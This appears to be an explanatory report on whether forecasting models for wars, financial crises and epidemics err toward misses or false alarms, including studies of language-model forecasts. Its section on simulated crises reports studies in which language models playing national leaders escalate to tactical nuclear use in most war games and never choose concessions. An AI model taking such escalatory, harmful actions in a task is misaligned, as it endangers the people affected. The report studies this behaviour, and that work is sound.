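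The war did not subside in the first half of 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated that Russia alone was suffering more than 30,000 casualties a month, according to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026). CSIS estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.4 million casualties since February 2022, including the missing, and that up to 450,000 of these were deaths. If the same share of casualties died in 2026, Russian deaths alone would have passed the projected 28,300 in about three months. This is not a direct test of the projection, because UCDP counts only deaths it can verify and so reports lower totals. But civilian casualties were rising too. June was the worst month since April 2022, with at least 293 civilians killed, according to *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half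 of 2026* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. The projection for Ukraine was almost certainly far too low, unless the second half of the year was much quieter.

A more direct comparison is possible for several other countries, because Our World in Data (2026) publishes UCDP's preliminary counts for January to June. It warns that many of these counts may be underestimates.

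| Country | VIEWS projection for all of 2026 | Deaths recorded, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | fewer than 800 |
| Pakistan | 2,000 | at least 1,506 |
| Nigeria | 1,900 | 1,556 |
| Yemen | 1,300 | 177 |
| Lebanon | not in the top ten | 4,365 |

The figure for Pakistan includes only combatants. The one for Palestine and Israel is an upper limit, obtained mainly by subtracting Lebanon's deaths from a regional total.

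If the second half of the year resembled the first, the projections were at least a third too low for Nigeria and Pakistan, and several times too high for Yemen and for Palestine and Israel. After the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, VIEWS had lowered its projection for Palestine and Israel from the roughly 14,000 deaths recorded in the first ten months of that year, but not by nearly enough. Undercounting could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. A model that reacts slowly to change would err in both directions like this.

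Lebanon was the clearest miss. It was not on the list, and Burkina Faso, in tenth place, had 1,200 projected deaths, so the projection for Lebanon can't have been higher than about 1,200. Lebanon recorded more than three and a half times that many deaths in six months, which was also more than VIEWS had projected for Sudan, third on its list, for the whole year. About two-thirds of the deaths in Lebanon came after March, so monthly updates could have caught part of the escalation even though the annual list did not.

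Iran was not on the list either. ACAPS's *Four scenarios for the US Israel Iran regional conflict* (2026) reports that the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026 and that the two countries agreed a deal to end the war on 18 June, after five weeks of fighting and ten of diplomacy. A list of expected death tolls is a poor guide to such a war, even if the model assigns it a substantial probability. A 5% chance of 10,000 deaths gives an expected toll of 500, too low for the top ten, and a model that minimises error on a log scale would forecast less than one death.

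PRIO also cites the system's record of identifying the deadliest countries. Its top ten included seven of the ten deadliest in 2024 and six in 2023. Ten countries picked at random from the whole world would usually include none or one, so the system has skill at ranking. However, much of that skill may reflect the fact that wars often continue from one year to the next, and a fairer test would compare VIEWS with the previous year's list of the deadliest countries. The rankings also can't show whether the projected death tolls are too low, or whether the system misses more countries than it wrongly includes. Comparing two lists of ten always gives equal numbers of those two errors.

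### Overprediction on fine maps

VIEWS also forecasts deaths for squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres, where the visible error can be overprediction instead. *The geometry of conflict* attributes the system's false alarms along the Kenya-Somalia border to smoothing. Only 0.2% of the observations in its data are above zero, too few for most models to learn exactly where violence will occur, so they spread the predicted risk over neighbouring squares.

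Many models assume that violence spreads between neighbouring squares in the same way everywhere. But fighting can move quickly between squares that cover the same city, such as Cairo, while neighbouring squares elsewhere may have little to do with each other. In the cases the study examines, one square or a small cluster accounts for most of the deaths for months on end, while violence in the surrounding squares seldom lasts. A forecast of a steady, moderate death toll in those surrounding squares will be too high for most of them.

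The border example is only one case, chosen by the developer of a rival model, so it cannot show how often VIEWS overpredicts. But overprediction is likely, because the violence in a war can be concentrated in a small area. The VIEWS team noted in 2022 that the recent violence in Tigray had taken place in only two squares. A model could correctly forecast a war in the region and still wrongly predict violence in most of its squares.

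Such a map can mark too many places as dangerous and still understate the worst fighting. For example, if a battle will kill 70 people in one of ten squares and the model cannot identify which one, it may forecast about seven deaths in each.

| | Square with the battle | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Forecast of the average | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| Forecast that minimises logged error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

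The forecast of the average is too high in the nine squares where nobody dies and far too low in the tenth, where the battle happens, but its total is exactly right. An evaluator who counts squares will find mostly false alarms, while one who looks only at the battle will find a severe underprediction. A forecast that minimises logged error is still above zero in the nine squares without deaths, and its total is too low as well.

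The same pattern can appear across countries that are equally likely to go to war, when only one of them does.

Comparing total forecast deaths with total actual deaths over a larger area, or over many countries and years, distinguishes blurring from a general bias. If the forecast total is right, the model has only put the deaths in the wrong places, but if it is too low, the model has underpredicted the violence overall.

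## What happens when a crisis changes the data?

Forecasts can also go wrong because the world has changed since the training data ended. Statisticians call this distribution shift: the data a model receives differs from the data it learned from. Crises tend to cause such shifts, so a model that is well calibrated in quiet years can fail in a crisis, when warnings matter most.

### Three kinds of shift

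A crisis can change the base rate. In 2007 and 2008, for example, banking crises struck many rich countries at almost the same time. A model that still assumes the old base rate gives probabilities that are too low. If its builders then retrain it on the crisis years, its probabilities will be too high once crises become rare again.

A crisis can also change the inputs while their link to the event stays the same. In the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, weekly covid-19 cases in the United States rose far above any earlier count. When inputs go beyond the range of the training data, a tree-based model's forecast stays flat and will be too low if the danger keeps rising, while a straight-line forecast keeps climbing and will be too high if the danger levels off.

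The link between a model's inputs and the event it predicts can also change. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Americans searched the web for pneumonia and bronchitis less than they normally would have at that level of flu. A model misses events when its usual warning signs stop appearing, and it raises false alarms when those signs appear for other reasons.

In the worst case, the link between a model's forecasts and what happens reverses. Singh ranked American stocks by the chance that their prices would soon become explosive, and tested the forecasts in five periods. In four of them, the AUC for forecasts ten days ahead was between 0.48 and 0.87. In the second half of 2010 it was 0.14, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the stocks that the model ranked as safer were generally more likely to become explosive.

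### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, but cases that lead to an event look the same as before, and so do cases that don't. The overall odds of an event rise from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11, and the odds in every individual case should rise by the same factor. A case scored at 5% has odds of 1/19. Multiplying by 11 gives odds of 11/19, which is a probability of about 37%.

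| Model's probability | Correct probability after the shift |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 73% |

Modellers can adjust a model's probabilities to a new base rate with the prior correction they use after rebalancing training data, but this requires knowing both the old and new rates, and nobody knows the new one when a crisis begins. Suppose a forecaster is watching 165 countries for an event with a base rate of 1% a year, and thinks there is a 2% chance that the rate has just jumped to 10%. Exactly one event in the first month is 2.9 times as likely at the higher rate, so the forecaster should raise that 2% to about 6%. Four events in the first three months would raise the original 2% to 83%, but four countries would already have had the crisis by then.

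The model's scores can give a clue that the base rate has changed before outcomes are known. For example, a calibrated model might have a base rate of 1% and forecasts that average 10% before events and 0.9% in other cases. If the base rate rises to 10%, the average forecast rises from 1% to 1.8%. The uncorrected forecasts then add up to less than a fifth of the events that occur, but a forecaster can work backwards from the 1.8% to the new base rate. This works only if nothing else has changed. If heavier news coverage had raised the scores instead, the same calculation would produce many false alarms.

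### Banking-crisis models and 2008

Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, studied 22 crises in 15 rich countries since 1970. Their models estimate the probability that a crisis will begin five to twelve quarters later. They tested the forecasts from mid-2005 to 2016, refitting each model every quarter on the data available at the time.

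Quarters in that pre-crisis window made up 7.5% of the record up to mid-2005 and 20% afterwards. The same correction roughly triples the odds for the later period, so a forecast of 8% should have been 21%. The logistic regression still gave useful warnings because it had a low alarm threshold of about 9%. It flagged 45 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters and 35 of the 241 quiet ones. Those 60 quarters came from only about nine crises, most of them part of the same global crisis, so this was close to a single test.

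The outdated base rate hurt the predictions more when Beutel and colleagues switched to another list of crises. With that list, pre-crisis quarters were relatively rare in the training years but made up 68% of the test period, which ended in 2012. The Brier scores became markedly worse, which they attribute partly to predicted probabilities that stayed too low until the crisis hit most of the countries at once.

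They also compared logistic regression with four machine-learning methods, using a score that equals recall minus the false positive rate. With all ten inputs, a random forest scored 0.99 on the data it was fitted to but almost zero in the forecasting test, no better than always or never warning. Logistic regression scored 0.51 on the fitted data and 0.61 in the forecasting test. The forest's near-perfect fit was a reason for suspicion, because crises depend partly on chance. Beutel and colleagues cite a simulated economy in which even forecasts based on the true probabilities missed about a third of crises.

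Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, using annual data for 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. They set each model's threshold to catch 80% of pre-crisis years. At those thresholds, a variant of the random forest flagged 18% of quiet years, while logistic regression flagged 31%.

That comparison used cross-validation, which let the models learn from later crises when predicting earlier ones. Bluwstein and colleagues chose it because there are too few crises for a forecasting test to separate the models reliably. They also ran a forecasting test, training only on earlier years, and the AUC for 2004 to 2016 was 0.870 for the forest variant and 0.867 for logistic regression. None of the differences between models was statistically significant. They had rebalanced every training set to have equal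 numbers of crisis and non-crisis cases, because the share of crises jumped after 2008 and would otherwise have made the probabilities incomparable.

In *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), Holopainen and Sarlin found that machine learning did better in a forecasting test that also refitted the models over time, which is harder to reconcile with Beutel and colleagues' results. Beutel and colleagues point out that more than 95% of the pre-crisis cases in that study fell in the test period, so the models had very few to learn from at the start. In *Forecasting Financial Crises with Public Macro-Demographic Indicators*, Bei and Zhu (2026) concluded that simpler models can match or surpass more complex ones. For 2007–08 itself, the evidence does not show a reliable advantage for machine learning, but both approaches could have warned many countries in advance.

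### Google Flu Trends: a miss, then an overshoot

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates appeared one to two weeks before the official figures.

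A new flu virus reached the United States in spring 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured each wave by adding up the weekly illness above the normal level for the season. By this measure, Google's live estimates captured 3% of the first wave nationally. At the peak in New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency visits, while the model's estimate was 1.4%.

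A team from Google and the CDC investigated the failure. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found that 48% of the model's search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, or their symptoms. These searches fell below the level that past flu seasons implied, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the illness. Because the training data held only ordinary winter outbreaks, the model had selected searches that tracked flu in winter but not in a spring pandemic.

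In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one trained partly on data from the first wave. The new model used about 160 searches, most of them more directly related to flu. In live use it captured 74% of the autumn wave, which was a large improvement but still too low.

The updated model then made the opposite error. In the 2012–13 season, its estimates of excess illness were 2.7 times the official figure, and it signalled the start of the epidemic eight weeks early, as it had the season before. The weekly estimates still rose and fell with the official figures, with a squared correlation of 0.90, so correlation, which Google had used to choose the searches, could not reveal the overestimate. Google recalibrated the model again for 2013–14, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance,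 reports that Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### Covid-19 forecasts at turning points

Starting in 2020, the CDC and a group of universities collected forecasts of covid-19 cases from dozens of teams. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of these forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead for counties, states and the whole country. Each forecast included a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual number of cases 95% of the time. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the intervals contained the actual number less than half the time.

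The teams generally forecast too few cases when numbers were rising and too many when they were falling. One method can produce both errors. For example, suppose cases have been steady at 100 a week, then rise to 200, 400 and 800 before falling to 400 and 200.

| Week | Actual cases | Forecast that repeats last week | Forecast that continues last week's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
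| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| 5 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

A forecast that repeats last week's number is too low while numbers rise and too high while they fall. One that continues last week's growth is wrong only at the turning points, but just after the peak it is four times too high. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (2026) reports similar errors in Australia, where combined forecasts tended to be too low when waves began and to predict much larger peaks than occurred.

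Lopez and colleagues compared state-level forecasts of COVID-19 cases and found that only seven US teams beat a baseline that repeated the last week's number. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, actual cases fell outside the combined forecast's intervals in most places, even when the forecast was for only one week ahead. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts that month. Forecasts of deaths did better, probably because forecasters could use reported cases as an early sign of deaths but had no similar early sign of cases.

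European researchers had similar trouble predicting COVID-19 cases. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the combined forecast failed to beat a simple baseline three and four weeks ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that flu forecasts became less accurate when hospital admissions changed quickly, and suggests that a lack of comparable past data contributed to their narrow prediction intervals.

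### How a crisis distorts the inputs

Crises can also corrupt the measurements that models rely on. Reporting delays make the latest figures look too low. If cases grow by 20% in a week but 30% of the new week's reports arrive late, the reported count falls by 16%. A model that follows the trend will then forecast a decline during an outbreak. Covid-19 data also changed because states altered their definition of a case and people began testing at home. But when Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised figures, their results hardly changed, so revisions do not explain most of the failure.

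News coverage tends to cause the opposite error, overestimation. Healthy people search for a disease that is in the headlines, and *Social media* gives this as one reason for Google's overestimates. In spring 2009, attention was so intense that Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks from their evaluation. Conflict models that count events in news reports face a similar risk, since a country can seem to have more unrest when it suddenly attracts more journalists.

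People also change their behaviour in response to danger. Early in the 2009 pandemic, Americans with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily, which raised the official figures that Google was trying to match. Governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the covid-19 waves, and *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* notes that testing strategies also changed. Only three of the 26 US models that Lopez and colleagues examined assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

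When a government prevents a crisis, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Bluwstein and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the false alarms in their study. A model retrained on such cases would associate the warning signs with the absence of a crisis, so its later forecasts of crisis risk would be too low.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the model to the new base rate, but this correction causes false alarms when the crisis ends. Suppose a model's scores for events and non-events follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, and an agency warns whenever the predicted probability reaches 20%. The table shows the results per 1,000 cases.

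| Base rate the model assumes | Crisis: 100 events occur | Calm: 10 events occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 caught, 4 false alarms | 3 caught, 5 false alarms |
| 10% | 72 caught, 72 false alarms | 7 caught, 79 false alarms |

During the crisis, the correction catches 45 more events but raises 68 more false alarms. If the agency keeps using it after the crisis ends, it catches four more events and raises 74 more false alarms.

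Retraining can correct for a change in how the predictors relate to crises, as well as a change in how often crises occur, but it needs data from the crisis, and the model can overfit to that one episode. Beutel and colleagues trained a logistic regression only on the years from mid-2005 onwards and tested it on earlier decades. The alarm threshold rose from about 8% to 39%, yet the model flagged 38% of quiet quarters and still missed 35% of pre-crisis ones. A model trained on the earlier decades and tested on the later years flagged only 9% of quiet quarters. The crisis-trained model was also trained on far fewer cases, so the difference is not entirely due to the unusual period.

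Frequent retraining creates another problem, because the same score can mean different things from one version of a model to the next. Singh recalibrated each new model on the most recent data before testing it. Within each test period, the five-day forecasts ranked stocks well, with an average AUC of 0.82. When Singh pooled the periods, the AUC fell to 0.54. Replacing each probability with its rank among the same model's recent scores raised the pooled AUC to 0.88. But a rank doesn't show how likely a crisis is, so an agency that warns about the top 5% of scores will keep issuing warnings at about that rate in quiet times, when nearly all of them will be false.

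A shift detector is a check used to decide when to distrust a model. The usual kind compares new inputs with the training data, but in Singh's study it would have flagged the wrong period. The inputs had moved by 0.21 on Singh's scale when the ranking reversed in late 2010, but by 0.46 in another period when it did not. Singh therefore proposes checking whether the correlation between each input and the outcome has changed sign. For the ten-day forecasts in late 2010, it had changed sign for four of the 17 inputs. But it had also changed sign for six inputs for the five-day forecasts, which were among the most accurate of all. A user who withheld forecasts on this basis would have discarded good ones. The check also requires observed events, and Singh found the reversals only after the fact, so the study does not show that the check would have worked in time.

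Training on equal numbers of events and non-events may offer some protection. In late 2010, one of Singh's models trained this way still ranked stocks about as well as in other periods. But about half of the advantage Singh found for balanced training came from that one period, so the result could be a coincidence.

Forecasters can also admit more uncertainty. In the US covid-19 data, the baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, only because its intervals were wider. In the examples shown in the Australian study, the intervals were wide enough to contain the observed peaks, even though the central forecasts were too high. In conflict research, *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) uses a method that fits many possible curves to past violence, so the range of forecasts is wider for later months. The method ranked map squares in Africa better than an early version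 of VIEWS for the first three months, though slightly worse over three years. Those ranking scores do not test whether the ranges were wide enough.

Wider forecast ranges also cause false alarms, because they raise the probability of extreme outcomes. Suppose a hospital expects 1,000 admissions, with a standard deviation of 200, and prepares extra beds whenever the chance of more than 1,500 admissions exceeds 5%. That chance is 0.6%, so the hospital doesn't prepare extra beds. If the forecasters double the standard deviation, the chance rises to 11% and the hospital prepares them, even though it still expects 1,000 admissions.

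## Do language models err in the same direction?

A language model, such as GPT or Claude, learns mainly by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, not from a table in which almost every row is a peaceful year. The argument about class imbalance therefore does not apply directly. Text has a different imbalance, because newspapers cover wars every day but rarely report that a country stayed at peace.

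Suppose a country is at war in one year out of 50, and a war year produces 20 times as many articles as a peaceful one. Then 29% of the articles (20 of every 69) come from war years, although only 2% of years are war years. This uneven coverage works like oversampling, so a model that estimated the frequency of war from the text alone would overestimate the risk.

This is only a hypothesis. The same text also includes historical statistics and explanations of why most crises pass, and the further training developers do after the first stage may change how the models handle risk.

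### Forecasts from a country's name

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on 30 cases from each of 22 countries. The models saw only the country's name and the dates, and had to predict whether deaths in armed conflict over 30 days would rise more than 30% above the recent level. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 cases (20%). In a second test, the models also saw three months of conflict event counts. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

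| Forecaster | Escalations predicted | Caught (of 132) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, name and dates | 456 | 110 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, name and dates | 273 | 68 | 25% |
| Llama, with event counts | 201 | 42 | 21% |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 154 | 24 | 16% |
| Logistic regression, no country name | 256 | 78 | 30% |

Given only names and dates, both models predicted far too many escalations, as the hypothesis implies. But Llama gave the same answer every time in 18 of the 22 countries. It always predicted escalation in 13, including Sudan, Ukraine, Israel and Myanmar. It never predicted escalation in the other five, including Poland and Lebanon, although Lebanon had eight escalations. Llama had sorted countries into dangerous and safe ones instead of forecasting changes within them.

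Nemkova attributes the errors to uneven news coverage. The number of English-language articles per conflict event ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage per event. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five escalations there.

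Less coverage therefore went with more alarms. The study did not measure what share of the writing about a country concerns war, which the hypothesis depends on, so this pattern is not clear evidence against it. Articles per event can be high simply because a country has little fighting, as in Poland. Llama's constant alarms for Israel, the most heavily covered country, suggest that a reputation for war mattered more than the amount of coverage.

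With event counts, the number of alarms was closer to the true number of escalations, but most of the alarms came at the wrong times. Logistic regression made better use of recent data on deaths and events. It also raised too many alarms, which is expected because its training weighted the two classes equally.

### The same evidence, opposite errors

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, August 2026), which has the same lead author, gave both models much more information. It used 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026. Each case included conflict statistics for the previous 60 days, social and economic indicators, news topics and the forecasts of two tree-based models. The task was to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the recent two-week level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 65 cases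 (21%).

The researchers compared a single answer with several forms of self-reflection, in which the model reviews its forecast before settling on it. In the most elaborate form, the model named the kind of uncertainty it faced, such as conflicting sources, and then received an instruction written for that kind. In a control version, the program picked the kind of uncertainty at random. The false-alarm figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

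| Model and procedure | Caught (of 65) | False alarms (of 245) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, single answer | 25 | 90 |
| Llama, general reflection | 33 | 125 |
| Llama, matched instructions | 44 | 123 |
| GPT-4o, single answer | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, general reflection | 23 | 81 |
| GPT-4o, random instructions | 39 | 122 |

The direction of error depended on the prompt as well as the model. When asked for a single answer, GPT-4o was extremely conservative and Llama was alarmist, raising 115 alarms for 65 escalations. After reflection, GPT-4o was alarmist too, although the evidence had not changed. In one study, Llama was given only the country's name and predicted escalation in every Myanmar case. In the other, it was given the evidence and asked for a single answer, and it missed every escalation in Myanmar.

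Neither model showed much skill. Llama's single answers flagged 38% of escalations and 37% of other cases, which is close to guessing. Matched instructions raised these shares to 68% and 50%. That is a real improvement in telling escalations from other cases if it holds up, but one of two statistical tests could not rule out chance, and the method did not help significantly in 12 other countries. After recalibration, every version of Llama had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166, while forecasting 21% every time would score 0.166.

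An event with a base rate of 21% is not rare. It is about 100 times as common as conflict breaking out in a given month in a country that has been peaceful for ten years. All five countries were already in conflict, so the study tests whether models can predict that a conflict will get worse, not whether they can predict a new one.

### Are forecasts near zero too low?

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models to give probabilities for 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All the questions were about events decided after October 1, 2025. The table shows how four of the models performed when they were most certain.

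| Model | Average forecast, below 10% | Events that happened | Average forecast, above 90% | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.4% | 19% of 36 | 94.6% | 70% of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.8% | 20% of 10 | 93.7% | 31% of 39 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.7% | 26% of 38 | 94.8% | 38% of 61 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.9% | 36% of 73 | 94.1% | 46% of 39 |

Forecasts near zero were much too low. For Claude, about two events were expected and seven happened. If the questions were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Forecasts near 100% were too high, so the models were overconfident in both directions rather than generally conservative.

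The fifth model, GPT-5.2, gave 299 of the 300 events a probability of 50% or more, although only 40% of them happened. It may have reported its confidence in its yes-or-no answer instead of the probability that the event would happen. DeepSeek, which put 86% of its forecasts above 50%, may have made the same mistake, so the figures for Claude are safer to rely on.

Other studies found hedging, meaning forecasts that stay too far from 0 and 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system that searches the news, found that the best results required a statistical correction to push low probabilities closer to 0 and high ones closer to 1. Changing the prompt did little. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without access to news on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions decided from mid-2025 onwards, Claude Sonnet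 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, barely better than the 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. The models made similar, hedged predictions. These scores may overstate their skill, because Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026 and could have contained some of the answers.

Hedging overstates the probability of unlikely events, whereas Nel found the opposite in the lowest band. The studies used different models, questions and prompts, and do not support a single rule about the direction in which language models err.

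The usual correction for hedging, Platt scaling, is risky for rare events. It fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 10% becomes 3.6%, and a forecast of 1% becomes 0.1%. The correction may be right for the ordinary questions used to fit it. But if events the model forecasts at 1% happen 1% of the time, the corrected forecast is ten times too low.

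Many builders of forecasting bots forbid extreme probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 38% of prize winners in autumn 2025 limited their forecasts this way, and that these winners tended to score higher than the others. The likely reason is that answering one misread question with near certainty can cancel out a season's gains. For rare events, however, these limits create false alarms. If 100 possible disasters each have a true risk of 0.1%, forecasts with a 1% minimum would imply one expected disaster instead of 0.1.

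Prompts can also encourage conservative forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus told its own bots in their standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions, but a model that applied it too strongly would underestimate the chance of a sudden war. The published results do not isolate the effect of this advice.

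### How they compare with skilled people

Language models now forecast about as well as skilled people on general questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points, which could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Most of the leading bots combine several models and news searches. The best bot run by Metaculus itself used GPT-5.1.

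ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

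The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares newer models with outdated human forecasts, though the company sells human forecasting and so has an interest in the result. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that forecasters in the test receive the current market price for some questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters had beaten that price, so a good score on those questions may simply reflect it.

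Models can also appear well calibrated on average. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that all its selected models were better calibrated than the market baseline on 1,367 events, but 76% of these were sports events. None of these comparisons tests tail calibration, which average Brier scores barely reflect.

### Models in simulated crises

Language models' reputation for alarmism comes largely from war games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive and that their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

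Newer models still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of its games without one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

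Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint when models advised on a single decision. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions based on 76 crisis scenarios. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Each model chose actual use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never chose it.

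Part of the difference between the two studies comes from measuring nuclear use per turn rather than per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9% chance of nuclear use per turn would produce at least one use in about 26% of games. The observed rates were far higher, so the rules, the opponents or the model versions must also have mattered.

A fair objection is that the results depend on the set-up. In the benchmark, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though this gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in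 Japanese instead of English.

Fixed options can also force a model to pick an answer it would not otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people. In Payne's games, one leader's profile was risk-tolerant and unpredictable, which may have encouraged reckless play. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other scenario details.

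### Why an action is not a forecast

A player's choice depends on its goals and the downsides of each option, as well as on how likely war seems. If two governments both see a 10% chance of attack, one might threaten force because it expects the threat to deter the enemy, while the other might offer talks because it expects a threat to provoke an attack. Every simulation also starts in a crisis, so the share of games that end in nuclear use doesn't measure how often such crises arise.

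Payne had each model predict its opponent's next move before choosing its own, and recorded both the forecasts and the actions. Forecast errors are measured in points on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Average bias in forecasting the opponent | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 too high | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 55 too high | 149 |
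| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 43 too low | 97 |

Claude used nuclear weapons in the largest share of games, yet its forecasts had almost no bias. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression on average, even though it used nuclear weapons in most of its games.

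## Do misses or false alarms dominate in practice?

The alarm threshold largely determines which error is more common. Hits count towards both warnings and events, so

false alarms − misses = warnings − events

False alarms outnumber misses whenever there are more warnings than events. For the conflict forecasts of 2010 to 2018, a 50% threshold gave 50 warnings for 150 wars, and so 100 more misses than false alarms. These counts do not show which kind of error does more harm overall, because that also depends on how much harm each miss and each false alarm does.

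### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, and that acting averts a loss of L if the event was on its way. When the event has a probability of p, acting averts p × L on average and costs C every time. It is worth acting when

p > C / L

If averting the loss (L) is worth 100 times the cost of acting (C), the threshold is 1%. This matches the earlier rule based on the costs of false alarms and misses, because a false alarm wastes C and a miss gives up a net gain of L − C.

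L is the loss that acting would avert, which can be far less than the damage the event does. A less effective action therefore has a higher threshold, however severe the event. Suppose a war does $10 billion of damage and a peace mission costs $10 million. If such missions prevent one in ten of the wars they are meant to stop, L is $1 billion and the threshold is 1%. If they prevent one in 100, L is $100 million and the threshold is 10%.

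In *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, a talk on genocide warning, Ulfelder (2011) pointed out that a forecast can be useful even where prevention is not feasible, if it leads officials to plan for a crisis they had not considered. Planning takes few resources, so a forecast risk of 1% may justify writing a plan but not sending troops.

A low threshold produces many false alarms. Among cases with a risk of exactly 1%, 99 warnings in 100 will be false, and acting on all 100 still breaks even when L is 100 times C. So low precision is not evidence that an agency has set its threshold too low.

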